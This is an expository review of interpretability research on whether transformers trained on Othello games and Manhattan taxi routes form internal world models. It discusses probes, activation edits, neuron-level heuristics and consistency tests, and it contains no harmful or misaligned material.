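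The earlier linear probes failed only because of their labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, and give the example of a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. The neuron is a nonlinear representation of distance and a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. "Linear" therefore describes a relation between the activations and the labels a researcher chose, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a sign of understanding.

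Linearity does not show how the network computes the board. If a hundred local rules each shifted the network's representation of a square slightly towards "mine" or "theirs", their sum could lie along the same direction a more systematic procedure would use, and the same probe would read it. A deflationist can therefore accept all the probe and editing results and still think that a bag of heuristics produces the board.

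There is some evidence against the deflationist idea that the network stores several partial boards separately, perhaps in conflict. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested for other copies of the board. Probes on the activations after layer 5 scored 99.4%. The researchers then removed the directions that these probes used and trained new probes, which scored 33%, the level of a random choice among three states. They conclude that the network has only one representation of the board. This is plausible, at least for copies that a linear probe could find, but the 33% is odd because always answering "empty" would be right more often. The score may give the three states equal weight, or the retraining may have gone wrong.

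### Smaller networks, and larger ones

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks, and even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, picked a legal move about 95% of the time. A linear probe recovered the board from a one-layer network about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer network, where the probe's accuracy was 91%.

The researchers tested whether the networks used this information by comparing two possible next moves in the same position. They gave the network one move, then edited its activations so that the probe's output matched the board the other move would have produced. An edit worked if the network's scores then resembled its scores after the other move. In the eight-layer network, edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers seemed to have no effect on the predictions, although the probes were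 most accurate there. A network with four layers and one head behaved much like the eight-layer one.

The edits did not work in the one-layer networks. The researchers conclude that shallow networks contain a board without using it. That seems right, because only the scoring step follows the single layer. That step takes weighted sums of the activations and cannot check lines of discs, so the network cannot work out legal moves from an edited board and must predict moves by some other route. In terms of the four grades, this board is decodable but not causally used, and the probe's accuracy of about 91% measures only how well it can be decoded.

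Hazineh and colleagues also suspect that the large network relies on surface statistics late in the game, when few continuations remain. The late-game edits of Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg seem to count against this, but they changed every layer, while Hazineh and colleagues changed one layer at a time. If the network has both a board and a shortcut, the shortcut might override an edit to one layer but not edits to every layer.

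In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, T5, BART, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They trained each model both from scratch and from a version pretrained on text. After training on the full set of random games, every model picked an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates were higher after training on the full set of championship games, ranging from 3.3% to 13.7%.

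Pretraining on text did not generally help, and with little data it often made things worse. After training on 2,000 random games, GPT-2 made illegal moves 49% of the time if it had started from scratch and 74% of the time if it had been pretrained on text. When the models had to produce two moves at once, even those trained on the full set of random games had error rates of 2.8% to 6.2%. These rates are far higher than two ordinary predictions in a row would give, and Yuan and Søgaard take this as a sign that the usual one-move test may overlook deeper decision-making.

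They also compared activations between models. They fed the same games to two models, took the activations from the last hidden layer, and looked for a linear map W that turned one model's activations F₁ into the other's, F₂, by minimising ‖WF₁ − F₂‖. They did this both with and without specifying which activations belonged to the same position. They report high similarity, with an accuracy of up to 99% even without matched positions, and call this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

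That claim is hard to accept. The last hidden layer comes just before the scoring step, so its activations must contain the information that determines the next move. Two models that predict legal moves almost perfectly will probably have similar activations there, whether they use a board or heuristics. The comparison suggests that different models converge on similar solutions, but probing for the board and then editing the activations tests more directly whether those solutions involve a board.

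### When an edit changes more than it should

The average errors after editing are very low, but some edits go wrong. Baldwin describes an edit that changed the disc on a1 from white to black. This should not have affected the legal moves, but the network gave one of them a low probability. The probe showed that this happened because the edit had also turned the disc on b2 black. The directions for a1 and b2 were not at right angles, so a step along one was partly a step along the other.

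It isn't clear whether the network or the probe is the cause. The network may store neighbouring squares in overlapping directions. Or the probe, trained only for accuracy, may use b2 to predict a1 because the two squares' states are correlated. In that case, the probe's direction for a1 would mix information about both squares, even if the network represents them separately.

Because such errors add up when many discs change, Baldwin also tried replacing the whole board at once. Baldwin used a pseudo-inverse of the probe to compute a vector of 512 activations from the desired board, then overwrote the network's activations with it. This may destroy any information that the probe does not read. In about 28,000 such edits, the new board came from a different game. The network's output fitted the new board fairly well when the edit came after the fourth or fifth layer. After earlier edits,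 the old board mostly returned, and later edits seem to have erased what the network had already computed about the legal moves. The probes were most accurate after the sixth layer, so the most readable layer was again not the best one to edit.

Baldwin got a more surprising result by changing whose turn it was. In a position with White to move, Baldwin added the direction for "Black to play" after the first layer. The board read by the probe did not change at once. Over the next layers, the network rebuilt it to fit the new turn but made some mistakes, and two illegal moves appeared among its predictions. This suggests that the middle layers use the turn to work out which discs belong to which player. Editing one feature can therefore damage another that depends on it.

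In another set of games, each player had a favourite corner and chose the legal move nearest to it 80% of the time. Probes on a network trained with these games identified the favourite corner with up to 99% accuracy. By adding the probe's direction for a different corner, Baldwin could sometimes make a move towards that corner the most likely, but moves towards the old corner always remained likely, and stronger edits made all moves about equally probable.

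Part of the explanation may be that the habit is visible on the board. Players who prefer a corner leave more discs near it, and probes on the original network could already identify the corner 93% of the time, even though its training games contained no such habits. The new probe may have been relying on the positions of the discs as much as on any record of the player's habit. It was as accurate as the board probes, at 99%, but only the board probes supported reliable edits.

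### Separate directions, or a board?

A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. The probe doesn't connect "c4 is mine" with "c5 is mine", or represent that c4 is next to c5. If the network itself stored 192 unrelated facts, it would seem odd to call them a model of a board.

One approach to this question is to let features emerge without choosing labels in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, train it by minimising

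‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where x̂ is the rebuilt version of the activations x, and the second term penalises activity in the features h. On Othello-GPT, they found features related to the shape and edges of the board in early layers and to changing discs in deeper ones. They consider these features more distinct than what linear probes find.

Othello may be an awkward case for this method, because the penalty favours explanations with few active features, while every position involves 64 facts, one for the state of each square. Researchers can still check the features against the known board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) scores sparse autoencoders by how well their features recover the board, using the mine/theirs labels for Othello. In a chess model, an autoencoder trained on the first layer, where linear probes find very little of the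 board, scored 0.01. A linear probe scored 0.99.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead built a probe that has to treat squares and states as separate parts. Each square s has a vector r_s, which is the same whatever is on it, and each state c has a vector f_c, which is the same on every square. The probe turns the activations into a matrix B with a linear map, then computes a score for each combination of square and state:

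score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c.

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 52 numbers for each square and two for each state. It had 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe. To test whether general redundancy in the 192 directions explained the smaller size, the researchers compressed the linear probe to the same size by a standard method that ignores squares and states. Its accuracy dropped to 85%. The directions therefore seem to share a structure that matches the division into squares and states.

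The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. For each square, the researchers selected the closest vectors, taking as many as the square has neighbours, and about 60% belonged to true neighbours. The row and column distances between two squares explained 54% of the variation in the similarity of their vectors.

This helps address the doubt that the grid Li and colleagues found in their probe weights reflected only the tendency of neighbouring squares to be in similar states. Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations that encoded real boards with random vectors, so any geometry had to come from the boards or the probe's design. Distances then explained only 24% of the variation. In another comparison, with discs coloured at random, they explained 3%. A good part of the pattern therefore seems to come from the network.

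Edits based on the new probe brought errors close to zero, even when the researchers changed several squares at once. But they searched for the best edit strength separately in each test case, which makes low errors easier to achieve. They claim only that the linear directions can be factored into squares and states, not that the network performs this multiplication or uses the parts separately. A geometry that reflects which squares are neighbours would not prove that the network has a systematic model, since local rules about lines of discs would also link nearby squares.

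### How much the moves reveal without any flips

An accuracy of 99% means little until one knows how well a much simpler method would do. *How High Is 0.6?* proposes comparing every probe with two reference points. The floor is the accuracy that ordinary classifiers achieve from a limited description of the input, without the network. The ceiling is the best accuracy that the full input allows. The result is the share of the gap that the probe closes:

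U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling for Othello is 1, because the moves determine the board. The floor depends on what the description contains, which has to fit the question. A test of whether a network represents the effect of flips should use a description that includes as much as possible about the moves but nothing about flips.

The paper computes three floors from positions in 1,000 random games, each using more information than the last. The table compares them with probes on the released network, in percentages of squares.

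| Source of the prediction | Black, white, empty | Mine, theirs, empty |
|---|---|---|
| Floor: move number and the square's position | 62 | 62 |
| Floor: also whether the square was one of the last four moves, who played it, and its distance from the latest move | 66 | 66 |
| Floor: also whether anyone has ever played there, who, and how long ago | 80 | 81 |
| Linear probe | 74 | 99 |
| Nonlinear probe | 89 | 98 |

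The highest floor comes from predicting the board as if no disc ever flipped. These predictions are right on only about 65% of occupied squares because discs flip so often. The linear probe for black and white does worse than this floor, with U = −0.30. The linear probe for mine and theirs closes 92% of the gap, and the nonlinear probe does no better. The network therefore represents the effect of flips linearly.

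The one-layer network of Hazineh and colleagues reaches an accuracy of about 91%, compared with 99% for the large network. A board without flips already gives 81%, so the one-layer network closes only about half of the gap between that floor and the large network. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different games.

*How High Is 0.6?* applies the same method to other published probes, including some for the locations of places. It measures only what a probe can read, and interventions are needed to test whether the network uses that information. The paper acknowledges that estimating flips with heuristics would raise the floor and lower the share credited to the network, but it does not compute such a floor. The 92% rules out a network that ignores flips, but a network that gets nearly all flips right through local rules could reach the same score.

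## How the model computes the board: the "bag of heuristics" reading

An accurate probe does not show whether the network applies one general procedure for flipping discs or adds up many rough rules that each cover a few squares. In a July 2024 interim report, Lin, Schonbrun, Karvonen and Rager examined what the individual parts of the network trained on random games do. Their best guess was that it computes the board with a bag of independent heuristics.

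They looked mainly at neurons. Each layer's feed-forward network has 2,048 of them. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. If the sum is high enough, the neuron fires and adds a fixed vector to the stream. Comparing that vector with the directions of the linear probes shows which squares the neuron affects.

### A rule about four squares

The report's main example is L1N421, neuron 421 in layer 1. Layer numbers here and below run from 0 to 7, so layer 1 is the second of eight. The researchers name squares by row first, so A4 is on the top edge of the board, and B4, C4 and D4 run straight down from it to the centre.

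If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, neuron L1N421 pushes the readings for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". A move to A4 often captures the discs below it, which makes them "theirs" from the perspective of the player about to move. The rule doesn't need a condition that D4 is occupied, because D4 is one of the four central squares, which always have discs on them.

But a move to A4 can also be legal because it captures discs along the top edge or a diagonal. In the diagram, Black has just played A4 and White is about to move, so black discs are "theirs" and white discs are "mine".

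```
           rule right          rule wrong
         before   after      before   after
  A4       .        B          .        B
  B4       W        B          B        B
  C4       W        B          W        W
  D4       B        B          B        B
```

In the second case Black already had a disc on B4, so the move captures nothing in this column and C4 stays white. L1N421 fires anyway and pushes the model towards the wrong answer for C4.

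A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, follows the neuron through 50 games. It did not fire in the six games where B4 or C4 was still empty when a player moved to A4, and it fired in the other 44. In 37 of those, B4 and C4 were both "theirs", as the rule assumes. In the remaining seven, at least one was "mine". The table shows how the probe's readings for those squares changed from layer to layer. A reading counts as undecided if neither player's probability was above 80%.

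| Move to A4 | Square | Readings before the right one | Right from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 12 | B4 | "theirs" after layer 0, then undecided | layer 3 |
| Move 12 | C4 | undecided | layer 3 |
| Move 26 | B4 and C4 | "theirs" after layer 2, then undecided | layer 4 |
| Move 36 | C4 | "theirs" after layer 1, then undecided | layer 3 |
| Move 41 | C4 | undecided | layer 1 |
| Move 51 | C4 | "theirs" after layer 2, then undecided | layer 4 |
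| Move 55 | C4 | undecided | layer 3 |
| Move 58 | C4 | "theirs" after layer 0, then undecided | layer 3 |

Every reading was right by layer 4. At move 41, the reading was right after layer 1, the layer that contains L1N421, so other components must have outweighed the neuron immediately. At moves 12 and 58, one square already had the wrong reading after layer 0, before L1N421 could act, so other parts of the network evidently make similar mistakes.

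The neuron is also only one of several contributors. The researchers found it by looking for a reading that changed between layers. They chose C4 at the sixth move of one game, whose reading went from undecided after layer 0 to "theirs" after layer 1. They estimate that the rule explains 20–25% of that change. Two more neurons in the same layer supplied about another 30% of the layer's push, and both also push several squares below A4 towards "theirs".

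The network checks whether B4 has been played through two steps of inhibition. In layer 0, neuron L0N377 fires when a player moves to A4 and B4 has not appeared earlier in the move list, and this prevents L1N421 from firing. If B4 has appeared, three attention heads carry that information to the current position and keep L0N377 from firing. Neither step depends on disc colour, which explains why L1N421 cannot distinguish the two cases in the diagram. The researchers did not look for the corresponding check on C4.

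The network does, however, seem to record occupied squares in the same way all over the board. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* reports that layer 0 has one neuron for each of the 60 playable squares, which fires when a player has just moved there. Attention heads carry this information forward to later positions. One head mainly handles the previous move, another the move before that, and others look back at all of one player's earlier moves. The paper traces only the first two heads in detail. This part of the computation is hardly a heuristic, since every square in the move list is occupied, whereas the network computes the colours of the discs by approximation.

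### Neurons that detect legal moves

Lin and colleagues also studied how the network computes the legal moves from the board. They use the term "board pattern" for each line of discs that makes a move legal, and count 1,036 such patterns.

They found 610 neurons that each fire almost exactly when any one of a group of patterns is present, where every pattern in the group makes the same move legal. Each neuron's F1 score was above 0.99 over 60,000 positions. Neurons of this kind in layers 4 to 6 detected 75.2% of all patterns with an F1 score above 0.99, and 90.6% with a score above 0.9.

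The real coverage may be higher. An eight-by-eight board has 1,036 straight runs of three or more squares, counting both directions, but 76 of them start on a central square, where no one can move. If the percentages include those 76, the neurons detect about 81% of the remaining 960 patterns at the stricter threshold and about 98% at the looser one.

To test whether the network uses these neurons, the researchers switched them off in games that contained the matching patterns. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5% and changed the probabilities of other squares by only 0.03%. The effect is specific but small, which would be expected if several neurons support the same move. In layer 7, switching off pattern neurons raised the probability of the move by 15%, so these neurons normally make legal moves less likely. The researchers suspect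 that the neurons even out the probabilities of legal moves, because all legal moves are equally likely in random games.

Other neurons respond to the move number and hardly at all to which moves the players made. Such a neuron could be useful because some moves are unlikely at certain stages. For example, no player can reach a corner in the first few moves. The move number is purely a surface statistic, because it doesn't depend on the position of any disc.

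Lin and colleagues also report that the readings for individual squares rise and fall through layers 0 to 4 before they settle. They regard this as a sign that the network is adding up rules that often conflict. This is weaker evidence than their findings about neurons, because they trained their probe on a later layer and then applied it to the earlier ones, and some of the fluctuation may come from that mismatch.

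### Fitting decision trees to the neurons

Finding rules by hand is slow, and a researcher may remember the neurons that make sense and overlook the rest. Singh and colleagues (2025) therefore automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Karvonen and Rager also worked on this study, so it is more a continuation of the 2024 project than an independent check.

For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions. The questions could be about the state of any square, the latest move, or whether that move flipped a given disc. Each path to high activation gives a readable rule, such as "this square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is theirs and the one after that is mine". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.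 Layers 5 and 6 had the most neurons that fitted such rules.

The researchers then replaced the well-described neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activation, accuracy fell sharply, with the largest drops for layers 5 and 6.

A second experiment tested individual rules. For each playable square, the researchers chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose rules matched one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other did. If the rules are right, the move should lose much more probability in the first group. The table shows the results for all 60 squares and for the 48 outside the central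 four-by-four block.

| Measure | 60 squares, target pattern | 60 squares, control pattern | 48 squares, target pattern | 48 squares, control pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Move keeps less than 10% of its probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Move keeps less than 1% of its probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

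The strongest result is in the bottom right, where the target pattern has ten times the effect of the control. It depends on a demanding measure and on leaving out the 12 playable squares nearest the centre, which the researchers did after seeing poor results there. Measured by the average fall in probability, the target pattern's effect is only about twice the control's. Even on the remaining 48 squares, the move kept at least 1% of its original probability in more than 92% of cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that the neurons do what their trees describe, but that the network must have other ways of predicting the same moves.

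The researchers gave the trees the true board as input, so the trees are limited evidence of how the network computes the board. If a short tree can predict a neuron's activation from the states of a few squares, that is evidence that the neuron responds to the board, whatever moves produced it. This supports the two-stage account, in which the network first computes the board and then uses it to find legal moves. But the trees explain the second stage much better than the first, which includes L1N421.

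### An attention circuit that carries colours forward

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) focuses on the first stage. Most attention heads attend to only one player's moves, as Hazineh and colleagues had found. Maar adds that the heads distribute their attention almost identically in every game, with less on earlier moves, while the information they collect changes from game to game.

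Maar proposes that these heads copy the colour of each disc from earlier positions to the current one. They take something like a weighted average over the last ten or so moves, with the most weight on moves that flipped the disc. The result is roughly the disc's colour after its last flip. In one example, the reading for D3 did not yet reflect a flip three moves earlier. The attention heads in layer 1 corrected for that flip by changing the reading to "mine", which had been correct until the latest move captured the disc again. A neuron in the same layer then changed the reading to "theirs".

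To measure how much this explains, Maar built a simplified version of the circuit and compared its output with the real attention layers' output over 64,000 games. The outputs matched on which player owned a disc 81.8% of the time, and up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square. Random guessing between the two players would match about 50% of the time. Maar calls the circuit a rough approximation of something more complicated.

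Maar's tests did not support the other half of the account, in which neurons flip the discs captured by the latest move after the old colours have been copied. One candidate was the neuron in the D3 example, whose weights suggest that it fires when a player captures discs along the diagonal that ends at C2. Maar listed rules of this form for every end square, direction and number of captured discs, and matched neurons to them. In each test position, Maar then fixed all the neurons in a layer at their average activation except those whose rule applied. If the account were right, the remaining neurons would still have flipped the right discs. In most layers they did no better than when Maar fixed every neuron. The exceptions were later layers, where so many neurons matched some rule that much of the layer was left unfixed.

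Maar calls this "mild evidence" against individual neurons carrying out interpretable rules, and says the code may have a bug. Maar's rules are the exact flipping rules of Othello, divided up by line, whereas L1N421 ignores colours and is wrong about one time in six. A network full of neurons like L1N421 would probably fail Maar's test too. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that each kind of capture has its own neuron than against a bag of overlapping approximations.

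### Heuristics that produce a board

Lin and colleagues described the heuristics as the way the network computes its board representation. They did not claim that the network has no model of the board, though the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests this. They planned to rebuild the network by hand from the rules they found, and expected success to be further evidence that the network uses a board as an intermediate step. They said they could not rule out a single compact algorithm operating alongside the heuristics.

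The study is therefore compatible with the earlier probing and editing results. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda had already expected many early circuits to compute one shared world model together, and many later circuits to use it. L1N421 and the pattern neurons fit that description fairly well. Sharing a board also saves computation, because without one each pattern neuron would need its own way of working out the colours of the discs on its line, and the model would repeat the same calculations hundreds of times.

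The neuron studies give little support to the original deflationist idea that the network uses heuristics instead of representing the board, except for the shortcuts it seems to use late in the game. They do support a more modest deflationary claim, that the network has no general rule for how discs flip, only many local approximations whose sum is nearly always right.

Lin and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the network makes any mistakes, since a simple program for Othello makes none. The usual error rate of 0.01% applies only to the network's top move. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, instead let the network play 1,000 games against itself, choosing each move at random according to its predicted probabilities. Every move was legal in 885 of the games, which works out to about one illegal move in every 500, and the risk grew as the games went on.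 Approximate rules would make errors more likely later in a game, because late positions depend on more flips. But a network that computes the board perfectly could also give illegal moves a little probability through imprecision in its last layers, so the errors alone don't show where the fault lies.

Cao and colleagues also inserted illegal moves into games and trained linear probes to detect them from the activations after layer 5. The probes distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. When they also had to identify the type of violation, they did worst with moves onto occupied squares, even though occupancy is the easiest fact for the network to compute. A program that applied the rules to each move would begin by checking whether the square was free. The network's training games contained no illegal moves, so training did not require it to learn such a check, and it may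 process every move as if it were legal.

### Could the network have used a compact algorithm?

A reply posted under the 2024 report questions whether the network had an alternative to heuristics. A person who replays a game computes each board from the one before:

b_t = update(b_{t−1}, m_t),

where b_t is the board after move t and m_t is the move. Suppose the network finishes its board in layer 5. At the next move it would need that finished board as the starting point for its update. But each layer can read only the results of earlier ones, so the finished board for move t−1 is available at move t only from layer 6 onwards, when the board for move t should already be complete.

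In place of the replay formula, the network has to do something like

b_t^ℓ = F_ℓ(b_1^{ℓ−1}, …, b_t^{ℓ−1}),

where b_t^ℓ is its estimate of the board at move t after layer ℓ. Each layer works from estimates that are still unfinished. A component that calculated flips exactly would need to know the exact colours beforehand, which depend on all the earlier flips. According to the reply, the network can therefore use only information that is probably right, which is more or less what a heuristic provides.

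According to the reply, a general rule for captures might not be more efficient, because the network would have to apply it to every square and direction at the same time. In a transformer, this may take as many resources as having separate neurons for each part of the board. Another participant in the discussion agreed that the network's solution could be close to the best its design allows.

This argument rests on not being able to think of an alternative, as its author more or less admits, and nobody in the discussion proved that a compact method is impossible. Maar's circuit suggests what one might look like. At each layer, the attention heads copy forward the rough board that the previous layer computed for recent moves and correct it where a disc has flipped. If the feed-forward networks then added the latest captures, the same short procedure could run in every layer and improve the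 board each time. Maar also found that after each layer the board is accurate up to some point in the game and then gets worse, as it would if each pass of such a procedure could handle only a limited number of flips. This account still lacks a successful explanation of how the network computes captures. For chess, Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposes an algorithm by which a similar network computes its board.

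If the reply is right, the heuristics are weaker evidence for the deflationist than they seem, because shallow rules are more telling when the network could have learned something deeper and didn't. Lin and colleagues suggest instead that the network may be so large for its task that it has room to memorise many special cases. More layers should help if the obstacle is the missing feedback, whereas having fewer neurons should force the network towards more general rules if the cause is spare capacity.

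### Which explanation is simpler?

Both camps appeal to simplicity, and there are at least two ways to measure it. The first is description length. The best hypothesis H about some data D is then the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the length of whatever one still has to write down about the data after assuming it.

The answer depends on which data one wants to explain. If the data are only the network's predictions, the page of rules is the shorter hypothesis, even with a short list added for the rare illegal moves. A decision tree of the kind that Singh and colleagues fitted has up to 15 questions, each about one of 320 features, and 16 possible results. Writing down one tree takes very roughly 250 bits, so the 913 trees for layer 5 take nearly 30 kilobytes, or about ten pages of text, and they cover less than half the neurons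 in that layer.

The rules of Othello describe the data less well if the data include the activations. The rules don't predict that a neuron will push C4 towards "theirs" when C4 is "mine", or that a reading will be wrong after layer 2 and right after layer 4. A description based on the rules would have to list such facts separately, which begins to justify the longer description based on heuristics. The heuristics are thus a better summary of how the network computes its output, although the rules better summarize the output itself.

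The number of rules can also exaggerate the length of the description. A second reply under the 2024 report makes this point with binary addition. People add from right to left and carry as they go, which looks just as sequential as replaying a game. But a circuit can compute all the carries at once. There is a carry into column i if some column j to its right has a 1 in both numbers, and every column between them has at least one 1:

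c_i = OR over j < i of [a_j AND b_j AND (a_k OR b_k for every k between j and i)].

For 64-digit numbers, this expands into about 2,000 separate checks. A single line generates them all, but someone who examined them one by one might see a bag of unrelated local rules.

The pattern neurons resemble the adding circuit. The 1,036 patterns all follow from one sentence about straight lines, and most of the neurons that detect them are nearly exact. Calling this part of the network a bag of heuristics just because it consists of many local checks would be misleading. L1N421 is harder to describe this way. The adding circuit's checks are never wrong, but other components have to correct L1N421, and Lin and colleagues report that its rule does not carry over to other parts of the board. One could still look for mirror-image versions on the other three sides. If they exist, one description would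 cover all of them, but if the network uses different approximations for each side, the list of heuristics can't be shortened much.

Lee and colleagues found structure shared among the probe directions. This structure allows a shorter description of the model's finished board representation, but not of the computation that produces it, which could still be a bag of heuristics.

The second measure of simplicity is how much capacity an explanation attributes to the network, and this is the measure that the deflationist's principle of parsimony concerns. By this measure the heuristics are simpler, however many there are, because each neuron only needs to respond to a few squares and no part of the network has to represent a general fact about how discs flip. But an explanation without a board representation cannot account for the intervention results, so both sides now have to attribute one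 to the network.

The only question left for parsimony is whether the network also has a general procedure for updating that board. The neurons examined so far provide little evidence that it does. If the network has only approximations whose errors cancel out in ordinary games, it should fail first in positions where those errors no longer cancel, and it might sometimes make different predictions for two lists of moves that lead to the same position.

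## Tests of whether the model has one consistent world: Othello, street maps and orbits

Probes and edits examine a network one position at a time, so they don't show whether it treats two lists of moves alike when both lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues designed tests for this in 2024. The tests compare only which continuations the network accepts after different histories, so they need no access to its activations.

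### Why legal next moves prove little

Vafa and colleagues assume that the world is a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite number of states and a fixed rule for how each move changes the state. Othello fits this description, as does a street map on which a taxi makes one turn at a time. They count a model as having recovered the world if, after every sequence of moves, the continuations it can produce are exactly the legal ones. They prove that a model meets this standard if it always allows exactly the legal next moves.

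However, a model with no information about the state can predict almost perfectly. Their example is a simplified Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. Any column with room left is a legal move. A program that always gives every column a probability of one in seven stores nothing about the board. With columns 1,000 discs high, it still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states, because full columns are rare.

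Two such boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before their legal moves differ. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, guarantees that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other, so a test that uses long enough sequences can tell them apart.

### Compression and distinction on a small street grid

Suppose a taxi starts at corner A of this grid and can drive only right or up.

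```
  G → H → I
  ↑   ↑   ↑
  D → E → F
  ↑   ↑   ↑
  A → B → C
```

The compression test checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two histories that reach the same state. For example, the routes "right, up" and "up, right" both end at E, so the same continuations are legal after both. A model fails the test if it accepts the continuation "up, right" after one of these routes but rejects it after the other.

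A model could pass this test by ignoring the history altogether. The Connect Four program would never fail, because it accepts every move after every history. Distinction therefore tests whether a model separates histories that lead to different states. The route "up" ends at D and the route "right, up" ends at E. Right and up are legal next turns from both corners, but three longer continuations are legal only from D:

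- right, right
- up, right, right
- right, up, right.

Suppose a model correctly accepts the first two only after the route to D, but accepts "right, up, right" after both routes. It gets two of the three real differences right, so its distinction recall is 2/3. Suppose it also accepts "up, up" after the route to D but not after the route to E, although no street leads up from G. Two of the three distinctions it now makes are real, so its distinction precision is also 2/3.

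A neural network gives every move at least a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted only if the model gives each move a probability above 1%. In the compression test, they take a pair of histories, sample 30 full continuations after one, and check every move in them after the other. A single move below the threshold makes the pair fail, which is a very strict standard. If the continuations average 40 turns, each pair must pass 1,200 checks, and a disagreement at one turn in 1,700 would make about half of all pairs fail.

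### The taxi model

The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and built routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives the origin and the destination, followed by directions such as north or southwest. The researchers trained a separate transformer on each of three sets of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with street lengths slightly altered to imitate traffic, and random walks.

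| Training routes | Number of routes | Legal next turns | Intersection read by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 31 million | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The 100% figures are rounded, since none of the networks was perfect. The network trained on shortest paths also planned well, with 97% of its routes being the shortest possible, but it passed the compression test for only a tenth of the states. The network trained on random walks passed for half of them, though it would have passed for all if the researchers had compared only the next turn.

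The distinction scores for shortest paths are low partly because of how distinction is defined. A good predictor of shortest paths should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, but the test counts this as rejecting the turn. Random walks are a fairer test because they use all kinds of legal turns.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. For the random-walk network, they generated routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections. Their program drew a real street wherever a turn was legal. At an illegal turn, it added an imaginary street, choosing the end point that kept the following turns legal for as long as possible. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east and others that needed flyovers. For comparison, they took correct routes and put random errors into about one in five, the share of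 the network's routes that were invalid. The map drawn from these routes looked much more like Manhattan.

They then added detours by sometimes replacing the network's turn with another legal one. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network still produced 97% valid routes when the chance was 50%. At 75%, it produced 74% valid routes with random detours and 51% when the replacement was always the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

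The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map. A deflationist would expect this result, in which predictions and probes look excellent but small changes to the task expose large gaps. But a network with a good internal map could still produce routes that yield a messy drawn map if it tracked its position poorly. An error inserted into a correct route leaves the later turns intact, so the program can draw a short street to the right intersection. If the network tracks its position incorrectly, its later turns continue from the wrong place, and the program has to draw a street to that place.

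### A good map on which the model loses its place

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, argue that this is what happened. They examined the activations of the random-walk network and found a separate direction for each intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy on new routes. They then edited the activations to represent the taxi as being next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn led to the destination in at least one test case. That criterion is lenient, but the result suggests that the network uses the position it represents.

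The researchers also tested whether the network represents the streets between intersections. They inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a legal turn, and looked for the intersection whose direction grew most. This was the correct neighbour for 76.6% of streets, and the correct neighbour was in the top five for 93.3%. In another test, linear probes correctly predicted the next intersection for 89.2% of turns from intersections held out of the probes' training. These results are hard to explain if the network has only correlations between turns, but the paper's description of the map as "highly faithful" is a little generous, because the top-ranked intersection was wrong for nearly a quarter of the streets.

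The network navigates using a separate mechanism that represents the direction to the destination. When the researchers removed this mechanism, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. A network could therefore represent which turns are possible throughout the city and still navigate badly.

The errors seem to come from how the network stores its position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in the residual stream, and 90% of the variation among these directions lies in only 244 dimensions. The directions overlap, so a strong signal for one intersection also produces weak signals for others. When the signal for the true position is weak and the noise is high, the signal for a wrong intersection can be stronger, and the network may output a turn that is legal only there.

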